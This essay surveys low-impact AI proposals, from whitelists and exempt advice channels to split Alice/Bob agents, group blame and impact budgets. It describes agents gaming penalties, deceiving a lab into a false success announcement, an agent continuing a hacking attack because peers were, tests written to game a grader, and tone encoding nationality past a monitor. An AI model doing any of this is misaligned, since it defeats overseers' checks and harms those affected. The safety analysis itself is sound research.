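With the whitelist, the agent chooses the ordinary cure at any penalty weight between 0.005 and 0.9. The exemption raises the top of the safe range about sevenfold without moving the dangerous lower end. Designers who aren't sure of the right weight could set it far higher than before and still get a cure.

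The missing entry for hospital income causes a smaller problem. The agent could gain up to 0.2 by making up the hospitals' losses, perhaps by persuading healthy people to buy treatments they don't need. Intent verification would block this because replacing the lost income cures nobody. The two rules work better together than alone, because the whitelist makes the cure worthwhile and intent verification stops the agent from offsetting consequences that its designers forgot to list.

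### Whether an exemption needs human values

Researchers turned to impact hoping that "large change" would be a simpler idea than "harmful change". Much of that advantage disappears if the agent has to know which changes are welcome to calculate its penalty. Arbital acknowledges this problem for any rule that sorts consequences by whether they are acceptable or bad. Filan raised a similar problem on AXRP. Steering a hurricane into an important city would presumably count as a side effect, but he asked what distinguishes it from other changes to the weather except that people care about the city.

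Some researchers accept that the agent needs values and would have it learn them. In comments on Yudkowsky's 2016 article, Christiano proposed that an agent should treat an order to paint cars pink as evidence about which steps its user would approve of. People would reject plans with huge side effects, so the agent would learn to avoid such plans. It would need no special exemption for effects such as patients noticing that they are well, because people don't object to them.

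A critic in the discussion of the Arbital article argued that this should work at least as well as a separate impact measure. Suppose people would call 1% of big changes important. An agent that can recognize big changes can at least assign each one a 1% chance of being important and be cautious accordingly. Whatever else it learns about people's objections should only improve on that.

Yudkowsky replied that a concept learned from examples may fail in unusual cases, and that a planner searching for ways around the penalty will tend to find those cases. If people understood exactly what "low impact" meant, they could be more confident about how the agent would behave when it gained new options. As the critic showed, a good learner could match an impact measure, but a particular learner might not, especially as its plans become cleverer than the ones people labelled.

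Current practice is closer to Christiano's approach. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects models working as agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. A model that follows this guidance has to judge which effects belong to the task.

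Arbital replies more modestly that one task may have only a few good consequences that need an exemption. Once people have told the agent that a cancer cure is allowed to make patients feel healthier and leave more people alive and using resources, it can minimize most other effects. People have to supply only the values that bear on this task. They don't have to explain what makes a life go well or list everything the agent might destroy.

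Work by Zhang and colleagues gives this reply some support. Their robot was unsure about three boxes, three doors and a carpet, but only two boxes, one door and the carpet mattered, because no sensible route to the switch would disturb the others. An algorithm can find the relevant features before anyone has to decide whether the robot may change them. In the worst case, the computation doubles with each relevant feature, but in their experiments there were considerably fewer relevant features than unknown ones. A later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, presents a method that aims to ask about as few side effects as possible before either finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

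A house with seven uncertain features is much simpler than a health system, and the entries for a cure would need careful wording. "The population rises" should become something like "the population rises because fewer people die of this cancer, by no more than the number it would have killed". That wording excludes other ways of increasing the population and limits the increase. To write it, people must still understand how the cure leads to the effect, which is harder if the agent invented the method. An agent that plans beyond its current task may also gain from persuading people to add entries, so designers would have to make it indifferent to whether people add them.

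A short list of exempted results is most convincing for a task with a definite end and consequences that people already understand. Developing a vaccine for a known disease is close to such a task. The list is less convincing for Christiano's examples of improving institutions or negotiating agreements, because almost every change this work makes is part of its purpose, and people disagree about which changes they want.

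## Letting the agent advise while people act

Designers who can't list every welcome consequence of a cure could instead exempt only the message telling people how to make it. People then decide whether to use the cure, and their actions cause most of the physical change. Armstrong and Levinstein propose two ways to arrange this.

### Exempting the message

In the simpler arrangement, the agent loses points for all its effects on the world except those of its message, O. The formula is their original comparison of probabilities with the AI on and off, except that it now assumes people receive the same message either way:

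I = max over v of |P(v | AI on, O) − P(v | AI off, O)|

The second probability makes sense only if O could appear with the AI off. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore add a device that sends a random message if the AI never starts. The message will almost never be sensible, but the formula only requires that it could be O.

In the earlier disease example, the agent raised the chance of keeping deaths low from 1% to 95%, so I was 0.94. Suppose the agent now only sends people the formula for a drug. If the random device had printed the same formula, people would have tested and used the drug in the same way. The chance is 95% in both cases, so I is 0. The agent can therefore send its message at any penalty weight w, and designers can set w high enough to discourage everything else. If the agent also copied itself onto hospital computers, the copying would happen only with the AI on, so the penalty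 would apply in full.

This works only if people have no other way to find out whether the AI is running. If a power meter showed that it was off, they would discard the formula as gibberish, and I would return to 0.94. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put the AI in a sealed box to hide whether it is on, and rely on the penalty to restrain it. A discussion under *Reduced impact AI no back channels* adds that if people will run a second AI only once they know the first one worked, they must learn this solely from the contents of the message.

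The message itself remains unsafe. Suppose the drug cures the disease but makes patients infertile ten years later. The same formula from the random device would have done the same harm, so the infertility adds nothing to I, and an agent scored only on cures has no reason to pick a different drug. The exemption would also cover a computer program that spreads across the internet once somebody runs it. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message "can still be very dangerous". Their method confines the risk to the message by blocking the agent's other routes to influence.

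### Waiting for an announcement of success

The second arrangement restricts the message too. Designers put another source of sensible messages in the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a random draw from a list, to take over if the AI is off. Without an exemption, the agent would keep its impact low by imitating that source perfectly, and so be useless. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare only the worlds in which people later announce that the advice was good.

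In their example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random draw picks one. People later make an announcement, A, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others. With the AI off, the probability of A is 1/1000. The impact formula is the same as before, with A in place of O.

Suppose the agent can pick the winner 30% of the time. It then makes the announcement 300 times as likely, but incurs no penalty, because the formula compares worlds in which the announcement has happened. A world in which people got rich on good advice looks much like one in which they got rich on a lucky draw. If the agent had made its stock win by wrecking the other 999 companies, the world would look quite different, and the penalty would be large. Armstrong and Levinstein call the agent a "probability pump" because it makes people more likely to get a result they could have had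 by chance.

They warn that it would be very dangerous to make the announcement the agent's goal, because the agent could then get people to announce a success that hadn't happened. With the agent off, nobody is trying to cause the announcement, so it is a fairly reliable sign that the stock did well. The penalty then requires the world with the agent on to resemble the world with it off.

However, success by chance must not be too unlikely. Imagine a library of a million compounds, one of which cures the disease, and a laboratory that wrongly announces a cure in one test out of 10,000. With the AI off, a false announcement is 100 times as likely as a true one. The agent's world would be compared mostly with worlds in which the laboratory made a mistake, and a world in which the agent tricked the laboratory would closely resemble those. Stock prices are public, so a false announcement of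 them is much less likely. If the chance of a false announcement were one in a million, about 99.9% of announcements with the AI off would be true.

The formula also ignores worlds in which no announcement comes. An agent whose advice usually fails, and does terrible damage when it fails, could have a measured impact of zero. Designers could probably fix this by making the same comparison for the failures and penalizing the larger of the two differences.

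A fixed list of options itself offers some protection. Choosing one stock in a thousand conveys only about 10 bits of information, and people can review the list beforehand and remove any option they would regret, whereas they couldn't review every possible ten-page report this way.

### Proofs, forecasts and breast scans

Three recent cases give some idea of how much valuable work would fit this form. None of the systems used an impact penalty, so the cases are evidence about what people can gain from an AI's answers, not about whether a penalized agent would provide them.

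Mathematics is the first example. According to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, OpenAI's ChatGPT solved the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a question about routing flows through a network, and Dmitry Rybin announced the result on X. Such a solution is text that mathematicians can use without giving the AI control of anything.

Weather forecasting is closer to the protective work that critics expect a low-impact agent to neglect. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people in the past 50 years. The company's model now predicts them three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model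 predicted from the start that it would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

People still decide what to do with these forecasts. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center, who said that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. Specialists choose which models to trust for a given storm and blend them. An extra day of warning can save lives even if the AI doesn't close roads or move people itself.

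*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the usual two radiologists. In both groups, radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The AI did slightly more than advise, because it also sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, puts the reduction in reading work at 44%.

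An agent that only advises can therefore do valuable and protective work, particularly when the hard part is finding something out. It is much less suited to tasks that need a quick physical response. In the dam example, only the robot was near enough to close the valve. A robot that could only send messages might get the residents out in time, but it could not save their houses. It would also need a reason to send the warning. Exempting a message from the penalty doesn't add a reward for sending it, so a robot scored only on its flower bed would still gain nothing by mentioning the dam.

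Advice also helps only if people use it well. In the one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4, a model several generations old by 2026, scored 76%. That was only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors without it, even though the model alone scored 92%.

People can also follow bad advice. In other studies that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions from an AI sharply reduced the accuracy of people reading scans, and misled even doctors who had been trained in using AI. In one study of colonoscopies, doctors working without AI detected growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or weaker studies. If relying on AI does erode skill, people may gradually get worse at noticing an adviser's mistakes.

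### Short answers with wide consequences

Even a very short answer can have large effects on the world. RSA encryption, which protects much online communication, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. According to Scientific American, RSA Security published a list of such numbers in 1991 and offered cash prizes for factoring them. Gudipati (2026) reports in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that Eric Lu factored one of them, RSA-260, on September 3, 2026, breaking a record that had stood since February 2020.

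Cook's *New RSA number factored* reports that Lu's number is 862 bits long. The physical effects of factoring it were some electricity use and two 130-digit primes, which an AI adviser could send in a few lines.

Researchers use factoring records to recommend encryption key lengths, according to SciTechDaily. Its report on the 829-bit record of 2020 gives 2,048 bits as the minimum for current practice. A 1,024-bit key is only 162 bits longer than Lu's number. Anyone still using such keys has good reason to replace them, and anyone who stored old messages encrypted with them may eventually be able to read those messages.

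Reports of software flaws have had a more immediate effect. AI recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Organizations hurried to install the fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws. An internal network at the US National Security Agency went down in November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to this patching, which he said had left some systems unable to restart.

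*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused that week's outages. The account comes from three unnamed people. The government says there is no sign that the outages were connected, and Microsoft says its own did not stem from AI. The growth in patching is easier to establish. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Testing each fix as much as before would take an organization about eight times as much staff time.

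Here the AI did what people wanted. The flaws were real, people chose to install the patches, and leaving the flaws open might well have been worse. But the human decision, which is supposed to be the safeguard, was rushed because the organizations knew attackers had similar tools.

An exempt channel would have assigned zero impact to a report of any of these flaws. Conditioning on an announcement might work better if designers wrote the condition narrowly. Human researchers regularly find flaws in PHP, so one more report would be normal, but hundreds in a month would be unusual. A measure of the agent's own power could miss the problem, because a published flaw or factoring method gives new abilities to everyone who reads about it.

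### What people can check

A proof is the safest kind of message because people don't need to trust whoever wrote it. A proof checker tests each logical step and rejects any false one, however clever or hostile the author is. People still have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, but they can do this by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. The factors of a number are even easier to check, since anyone can multiply them.

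Without such a test, checking can take a lot of work. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* reports that Claude found an improved attack on AES, a standard encryption method, within days. Anthropic's researchers then spent hundreds of hours validating it and preparing the paper.

Nobody can check a hurricane forecast in advance, but each storm tests the model again, and after a few seasons forecasters know roughly how far to trust it. This track record protects people only if the model behaves the same way when the stakes are high. That is a reasonable assumption about a weather model, but a riskier one about an agent that can tell which of its answers matter, because it could give good advice on minor questions and then bad advice on an important one.

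These checks also establish only that an answer is correct. The factors of RSA-260 pass every test of accuracy, and so does a true report of a flaw in PHP. A proof checker can't help people judge whether publishing an answer is safe, because that depends on who will read it and what they will do.

Checking protects people least when the message is a plan that nobody can evaluate. Suppose an agent proposes a reform of a country's banking system. Experts can check the arithmetic and look for obvious traps, but they can't tell how the banks will behave in ten years. If the agent has found 50 plans that look equally good to them, the agent's score determines which one they see. Their approval gives no protection against a mistake in that score, even though they could have rejected any plan. Advice on how to align other AIs may well have the same problem.

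People can make some of these questions easier to check. In a comment on Armstrong's *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy considers an agent working out where to aim a laser at an asteroid. If people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, she argues, they can build a safe system that solves only the mathematics. If the agent has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" coordinate could influence the world in a way people didn't intend.

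People can also use the model to check the answer, by putting it into the equations and seeing whether the beam hits. They have no comparable model of the human body, so they would still need clinical trials for a new drug. A trial that ended after five years would miss infertility that appeared after ten.

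## Splitting a large result between agents that each expect little effect

Armstrong and Levinstein use the asteroid to show how low-impact agents could achieve something enormous without anyone exempting their messages from the penalty. A laser could deflect the asteroid if somebody supplied the right coordinates. If the asteroid has a 90% chance of hitting the Earth and a well-aimed laser cuts this to 9%, an AI that supplies the coordinates changes the probability of a collision by 0.81. At a penalty weight of 10, it would lose 8.1 points for a task worth at most 1, so it does nothing.

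Armstrong and Levinstein therefore divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob.

1. Alice's task is to output the correct x-coordinate, and Bob's is to output the correct y-coordinate.
2. Designers make each AI care only about situations in which the other one is off.
3. With Bob off, the laser has no proper y-coordinate and will almost certainly miss. If the chance of a lucky hit is one in a million, Alice's penalty for giving the right x-coordinate is less than 0.00001, so Alice gives it.
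4. Bob gives the right y-coordinate for the same reason.
5. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

The penalty still discourages anything that would change the world whether or not Bob was on, such as Alice copying itself onto other computers.

### What each agent has to care about

Alice doesn't have to believe that Bob is off. In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong shows that designers can get the same behaviour by changing what an agent values. When Alice compares two possible outputs, the expected gain from choosing one over the other is

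P(Bob on) × (gain if Bob is on) + P(Bob off) × (gain if Bob is off)

If Alice's score is the same whatever it does while Bob is on, the first term is zero. Even if Alice thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that Bob is off, the right coordinate still scores about 0.001 higher than a wrong one, and nothing offsets that difference. Armstrong prefers this to giving an AI false beliefs, which may not last.

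The method assumes that Alice can't influence whether Bob is on. If Alice expected 1 point with Bob off and none with Bob on, it would gain by switching Bob off. Designers can remove this incentive by adding a constant to Alice's score when Bob is on, so that Alice expects 1 point either way. But the two expectations can become unequal as Alice learns more, so designers must correct for every event that might come first.

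People judge that saving the Earth is good when they connect the two outputs to the laser, so neither AI has to make that judgement or distinguish this result from other large changes. This is the scheme's main attraction, because a list of exempt effects requires someone to describe the good result precisely enough to exclude bad ones.

The job must be divisible into parts that are useless alone. Designers can split even a yes-or-no answer this way. They pick an unrelated puzzle that the AIs can solve and people can't. Its answer must be equally likely to be yes or no and matter to nobody. One AI reports whether the real answer matches the puzzle's answer, and the other reports the puzzle's answer. Either report alone is as uninformative as a coin toss, but together they give the real answer.

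Splitting a drug formula would be riskier than splitting a pair of coordinates. Only one pair of coordinates is correct, but many formulas might cure a disease, and some of them might also make patients infertile. If each AI supplies half a formula and assumes that the other half will be noise, it expects nobody to make the drug, so it incurs no penalty for contributing to a harmful one. People would have to check the complete formula themselves, as they would with an exempt message.

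The asteroid version has a similar gap. Alice plans as if the world will probably not survive, so harm that would come after the collision adds little to the measured impact. For example, Alice could raise money through a fraud whose victims won't ask for it back until after the asteroid is due. In 90% of the futures Alice considers, no victims are left by then, so the measured impact is about a tenth of what it should be.

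### Agents that can see each other

Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can look around, because Alice must act as if Bob were off even while she watches him move. In *The president didn't die*, Armstrong illustrates the problem with an AI that must always assume the US president died on a certain date. When the president appears in public, the AI must suppose that a conspiracy is hiding the death. Each time the AI fails to find the conspiracy, it concludes that the conspiracy is more powerful, and overwhelming evidence might lead it to conclude that the laws of physics are wrong. Such an AI could be dangerous in the real world even if its behavior would be perfectly good in the world it assumes.

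Changing Alice's values instead of its beliefs doesn't solve this. Alice may know that Bob is almost certainly on, but it still chooses its actions for the unlikely case that the Bob it sees is a trick.

Designers could keep Alice sealed away and have it build a helper that goes out and aims the laser. But Alice's goal doesn't restrict what the helper does when Bob is on. A helper programmed to do nothing harmful if Bob is off, and to start a nuclear war if Bob is on, would fully satisfy that goal.

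Such a helper can arise without malicious design. Armstrong gives the example of a vice president who would start a nuclear war on taking office but is otherwise harmless. If the president dies on April 1, an AI might prevent the war by following either the rule "launch a coup if the vice president becomes president" or the rule "launch a coup on April 2". If the president lives, the first rule does nothing, but the second overthrows a harmless government. An AI that considers only cases in which the president dies has no reason to prefer the first.

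Forbidding the AI to refer to the president's death wouldn't help, because it could refer to news reports of the death instead. It could also build another AI to find out whether the president had died and act accordingly.

### Grue

Armstrong and Levinstein connect this difficulty to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", even though the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first observed after that date. Similarly, a helper that is always harmless and one that is harmless only while Bob is off look identical in every case that Alice cares about.

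Grue's two-part definition is not enough reason to reject it, because green can be defined the same way. Goodman also defined "bleen", which is blue before the date and green after it. Somebody who grew up with both words could define green as "grue before the date and bleen after it", and would think green was the artificial concept.

In *Green emeralds, grue diamonds*, Armstrong argues that the kind of evidence the world provides determines which concepts are natural. People can learn an object's colour without knowing the date, but they usually need to know both its colour and the date to learn that it is currently grue. On an imaginary planet where a blue sun rises and sets while several green suns always shine, diamonds would look blue by day and green by night, and people would find a word for that useful.

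*Grue, Bleen, and natural categories* turns this into a test. Let X be "Bob is on" and Z the concept to be tested. For each piece of evidence e, calculate

P(X and Z | e) × P(not X and not Z | e) / (P(X and not Z | e) × P(not X and Z | e))

If Z is natural, this ratio stays the same whatever the evidence. For example, if Z is "there is a war", and X and Z are independent with a probability of 50% each, the ratio is 1. If a news report then raises the probability of war to 80%, the ratio is (0.4 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.4), which is also 1. If Z is instead "there is a war or Bob is on, but not both", the ratio again starts at 1, but the same report changes it to (0.1 × 0.1)/(0.4 × 0.4), or 1/16, which shows that this Z is artificial.

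Real evidence is messier, and even a natural concept will show some variation. Armstrong found no principled way to decide how much of it to allow, and was unsure about the rule he tried instead. A powerful AI could also change which concepts pass. For example, it could make bleen easier to observe than blue by smashing clocks, hiding objects in boxes and installing "bleen detectors" everywhere.

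Armstrong nevertheless tried to repair the asteroid scheme with the test in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. The helper's goals may refer only to natural concepts whose probability differs by a factor of less than 100 depending on whether Bob is on. Seeing Bob walk around is far more than 100 times as likely if Bob is on, so the helper can't react to it. A collision with the asteroid is only about 10 times less likely when the laser works, so the helper can still take it into account.

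The limit would also permit a hundredfold rise in the chance of nuclear war. One suggestion in the discussion under the post was to lower the limit to 2 and make an exception for an announcement that the asteroid had missed. That brings back the exemption for a good result that the split was meant to make unnecessary. Armstrong wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound.

### Whether the split is worth the trouble

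Vanessa Kosoy's comment about mathematical models, under Armstrong's post *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, is also an objection to using two AIs. With a model of the laser and the asteroid, one AI can safely supply both coordinates. Without a model, the x-coordinate may be dangerous, and asking a second AI for the y-coordinate doesn't change that. According to a reply under the same post, the asteroid example only illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs can keep their impact low and isn't a proposal for deflecting asteroids.

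The reply is fair, but it leaves the scheme without a clear use. The agents must be unable to observe each other, each piece must be harmless alone, and people must be able to trust the combined answer. For tasks that meet all these conditions, an exempt message would usually work too.

### When the same mechanism defeats the penalty

Agents can also have a large impact that their own penalties don't count, without anyone intending it. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that this can happen when two agents share a task and either would take over if the other stopped. With an inaction baseline, each agent compares the result of its work with a world in which the other does the whole job. The two outcomes are nearly the same, so each agent assigns itself almost no impact.

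The catastrophic plan has a score of 1 and an impact of 12. At a penalty weight of 0.3, the penalty is 3.6 points, so a lone agent rejects the plan. If the agent expects its partner to carry out the plan anyway, joining in adds almost nothing to the penalty, and even a small gain, such as finishing sooner, is enough to make it take part. The full penalty applies, and restrains the pair, only if each agent expects the other to stay idle.

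An agent could even build its own partner. At first the two would do only what the original agent would have done alone, so building the partner would count as a small impact. On the next task, each could treat the other as its backup. Designers could make the agent count the partner's effect on later tasks, but Arbital warns that an agent minimizing its impact across tasks might try to influence which tasks its programmers choose.

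Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that several low-impact AIs could have a large effect together. They propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but say this patches one problem without proving that no others remain. The patch works for backups, because an agent that ignores its backup has to count the whole effect as its own. But ignoring the partner is also what allowed Alice and Bob to move an asteroid, and it would equally allow two agents to make two halves of a weapon. The table gives the impact each agent would assign itself when the group's total impact is 1.

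| How the agents produce the effect | Impact per agent if it counts the others as on | Impact per agent if it counts the others as off |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two agents could do it alone | 0 | 1 |
| Both of two agents are necessary | 1 | 0 |
| 100 agents each add an equal share | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Designers could have each agent use the larger of the two figures. This would catch both kinds of pair, but it would also stop Alice and Bob from aiming the laser. In larger groups, some effects might need any three of twenty agents. To cover every possible group, each agent would have to consider more than 500,000 combinations of the other nineteen.

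Such a comparison doesn't help when the effects add up. At a weight of 10, each of the 100 agents loses 0.1 points and goes ahead, whereas one agent doing the same work would lose 10 points and refuse. People can therefore build an ambitious result out of modest contributions, but the penalty doesn't limit the total effect.

### Penalizing the group

One remedy is to measure the combined effect and divide the penalty among the agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, describe warehouse robots that cause no trouble individually but block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty, then estimates how much each robot could have reduced it by acting differently while the others acted as before. The robots then plan again, each with its own share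 of the penalty.

Suppose two robots incur a joint penalty of 10, the highest possible. One could have cut the penalty to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf, but the other had no way to reduce it. If we ignore a tiny constant, Rustagi and Saisubramanian's formula gives the robots raw blame of (10 + 8)/2 = 9 and (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so their shares of the penalty are about 6.4 and 3.6. The robot with a better option has the stronger reason to change, although the other is still penalized for something it couldn't prevent.

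Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations and on mobile robots, and found that it reduced side effects by changing only some of the robots' plans. It depends on a monitor that either has a specification of which joint effects are bad or can learn this from people. It also puts each robot's task ahead of avoiding side effects, which is reasonable when the side effect is a blocked corridor but not when it could be a catastrophe.

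Telling agents which of their actions caused a problem may preserve more useful work than penalizing them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* reports that a penalty made language-model agents grant fewer favours. The experimenters also tried an automatic check that traced broken software tests to the code responsible, and the results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

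*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that agents that would never spread misinformation on their own can still amplify a false belief by passing it among themselves. It also argues that agents may avoid deceptive alliances when tested alone but form them in a network. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that aligned individual systems can form harmful collectives. These are mostly arguments about alignment rather than experiments with impact penalties, but limiting each agent's impact has the same weakness, because the group's combined impact can still be large.

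Großmann also cites an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An inaction baseline would reward much the same reasoning, because one more participant adds little impact to an attack that will happen anyway.

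*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a larger version of the problem. It suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents with complementary skills, which work together as people do in companies and markets. The group could have abilities that none of its members has, so a penalty based on each member's power might not account for the power of the group. A joint penalty would require somebody who could observe all the agents and adjust their scores. The owner of a warehouse can do that, but probably nobody can in a market where many companies run their own agents.

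## Granting impact in steps that people approve

The owner of an agent can limit its total effect by allowing it a small amount of impact at a time. After each step, people review what the agent did and decide whether to grant it more. A project far too large for one grant could then go ahead as a series of small ones. This requires a unit for measuring impact and people who notice when a step is harmful.

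### A budget counted in paperclips

Turner's 2018 proposal supplies a unit. Designers build a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent sends it a signal. At every step, the agent estimates how much impact sending the signal would have, and this estimate is the unit, U. Designers then choose a whole number N and set the penalty weight to

w = 1/(N × U)

The agent accepts no plan with an impact above 1/w, so its limit is the impact of N paperclips.

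Suppose U is 0.001 and N is 10, so w is 100. Each unit of impact then takes a tenth of a point off a plan's score, so the agent can't use its budget freely. A plan with an impact of 0.006 uses six units and loses 0.6 points. The agent carries it out only if the plan scores more than 0.6 before this penalty.

An agent could cheat by making the paperclip device more disruptive, since a larger unit means a larger budget. Turner therefore adds a penalty of 1.01 for any action the agent expects to increase the unit. He also suggests estimating the impact of 50 similar actions and using the smallest positive estimate the agent has ever made as the unit. The unit can be smaller than the impact of a paperclip, but not larger. If the unit ever falls to zero, every action except the null action incurs the 1.01 penalty, so the agent stops and people can take it offline.

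The budget doesn't limit how much the agent produces. Turner expected that an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware would have roughly the same budget as before, but might make several times as many paperclips within it by working more efficiently.

Turner also had to make the agent take past penalties into account. Suppose pressing a button has a 50% chance of completing a task worth 1 point, and each press incurs a penalty of 0.1. Pressing until the task is complete takes two presses on average, so the plan is worth 0.8. The same calculation applies after every failure, so an unlucky agent would keep pressing indefinitely. In Turner's final formula, past penalties add up and count against any plan that involves doing something. After eight failures they total 0.8, so the agent gains nothing by pressing again and stops.

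The account resets to zero at the end of a set period. Turner wanted this period to be far longer than the agent's plans, and gave 100 years as an example. He saw that the penalty covers less and less of the long-term impact as the end of the period approaches. An agent may therefore gain by waiting until the period is nearly over, or by delaying an effect until after it ends. People could avoid a fixed date by resetting the account only after somebody has reviewed the agent's work.

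### Raising the budget

Turner would raise N from a small number in the paperclip-sized steps already described, and stop once the agent is useful. An agent with the wrong goals and a large budget might behave well until it could do serious damage. If designers start with a small budget, they encounter the same agent while it can do only a little. But they don't know which new plans an extra unit will permit until they try it, and Turner's later buffer theorem helps only if they can estimate the impact of the smallest catastrophe.

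Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this procedure invites people to be greedy. Turner agreed, and saw no reliable, automatic way to find the lowest workable and safe budget without bringing in human values. He still preferred raising N by hand to using a measure with nothing to adjust, because with such a measure nobody would know beforehand how much impact the agent would allow itself.

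Demski's worry is plausible because the evidence people see favours another increase. Each increase brings the agent closer to the budget at which a catastrophe becomes possible, but if people have raised N 30 times and got better results each time, the next increase looks safer to them than the first one did. People who control a powerful agent may also be tempted to raise its budget so they can use it for their own ends.

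Competition makes it harder for developers to be patient. Starting low takes time, and Turner also listed the extra computation and the work of building the measure as reasons for developers to cut corners. If each developer has a 5% chance of setting N too high, the chance that at least one does so and undoes the others' caution is about 40% with ten developers and 92% with 50.

### A hundred approvals

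Suppose a project to cure a disease needs 1,000 units of impact, and people grant 10 at a time. The project then needs 100 approvals. If each approval has a 1% chance of letting through a seriously harmful step, the chance of at least one such step is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, people would have to cut the risk of each approval to about 0.01%.

Larger grants need fewer approvals, but they don't necessarily reduce the risk.

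| Size of grant | Approvals | Total risk if each approval carries 1% | Total risk if the risk grows in proportion to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 50 units | 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 units | 10 | 10% | 65% |

If a grant of 100 units contains ten times as many opportunities for harm, and reviewers catch the same share of them, they gain nothing when the agent asks for approval less often. They gain only if they review a large grant more carefully, or if seeing more of the plan at once helps them spot a problem.

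Small grants do limit the damage from a single mistake. If the smallest catastrophe has an impact of 12 units, one grant of 10 can't cause it, although two can. The calculation also treats the mistakes as independent, but reviewers who share a blind spot will repeat the same mistake, even though they may make fewer kinds of mistake overall.

People can also approve a series of steps that together cause a harm none of them would cause alone. Suppose each step transfers 1% of a hospital's prescriptions from its doctors to the agent. Each step has an impact of 0.01 compared with the situation just before it, and reviewers have no more reason to refuse the hundredth step than the first. After 100 steps, the agent writes every prescription, though nobody considered a plan for doctors to stop prescribing.

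If Turner's running total of impact covered the whole project, 100 steps of 0.01 each would bring it to 1. If people reset it to zero after every 20 steps, it never exceeds 0.2. Reviewers would therefore need to see the total change since the project began as well as the latest change. The total change becomes harder to interpret over the years, because the hospital would have changed without the agent too, as doctors retired and new drugs appeared.

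### Rewarding each step separately

An agent with a small grant may refuse a job that it can't finish within that grant, as with any cap on total impact. People could reward each useful step, but an agent trained on the total reward might learn to choose early steps that make later rewards easier to get.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method meant to remove that incentive. The team at Google DeepMind included Shah. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, each action gets credit for the rewards that follow. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

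r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Training no longer rewards it for setting up a trick that pays off several steps later.

In the first experiment, a language model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. An automatic grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training and wrote better code, even though Farquhar and colleagues gave both versions the same feedback.

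In the second, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The experimenters had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, such as by writing favourably about a Welsh teacher's finances and sceptically about those of an otherwise identical English teacher. The MONA version did about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

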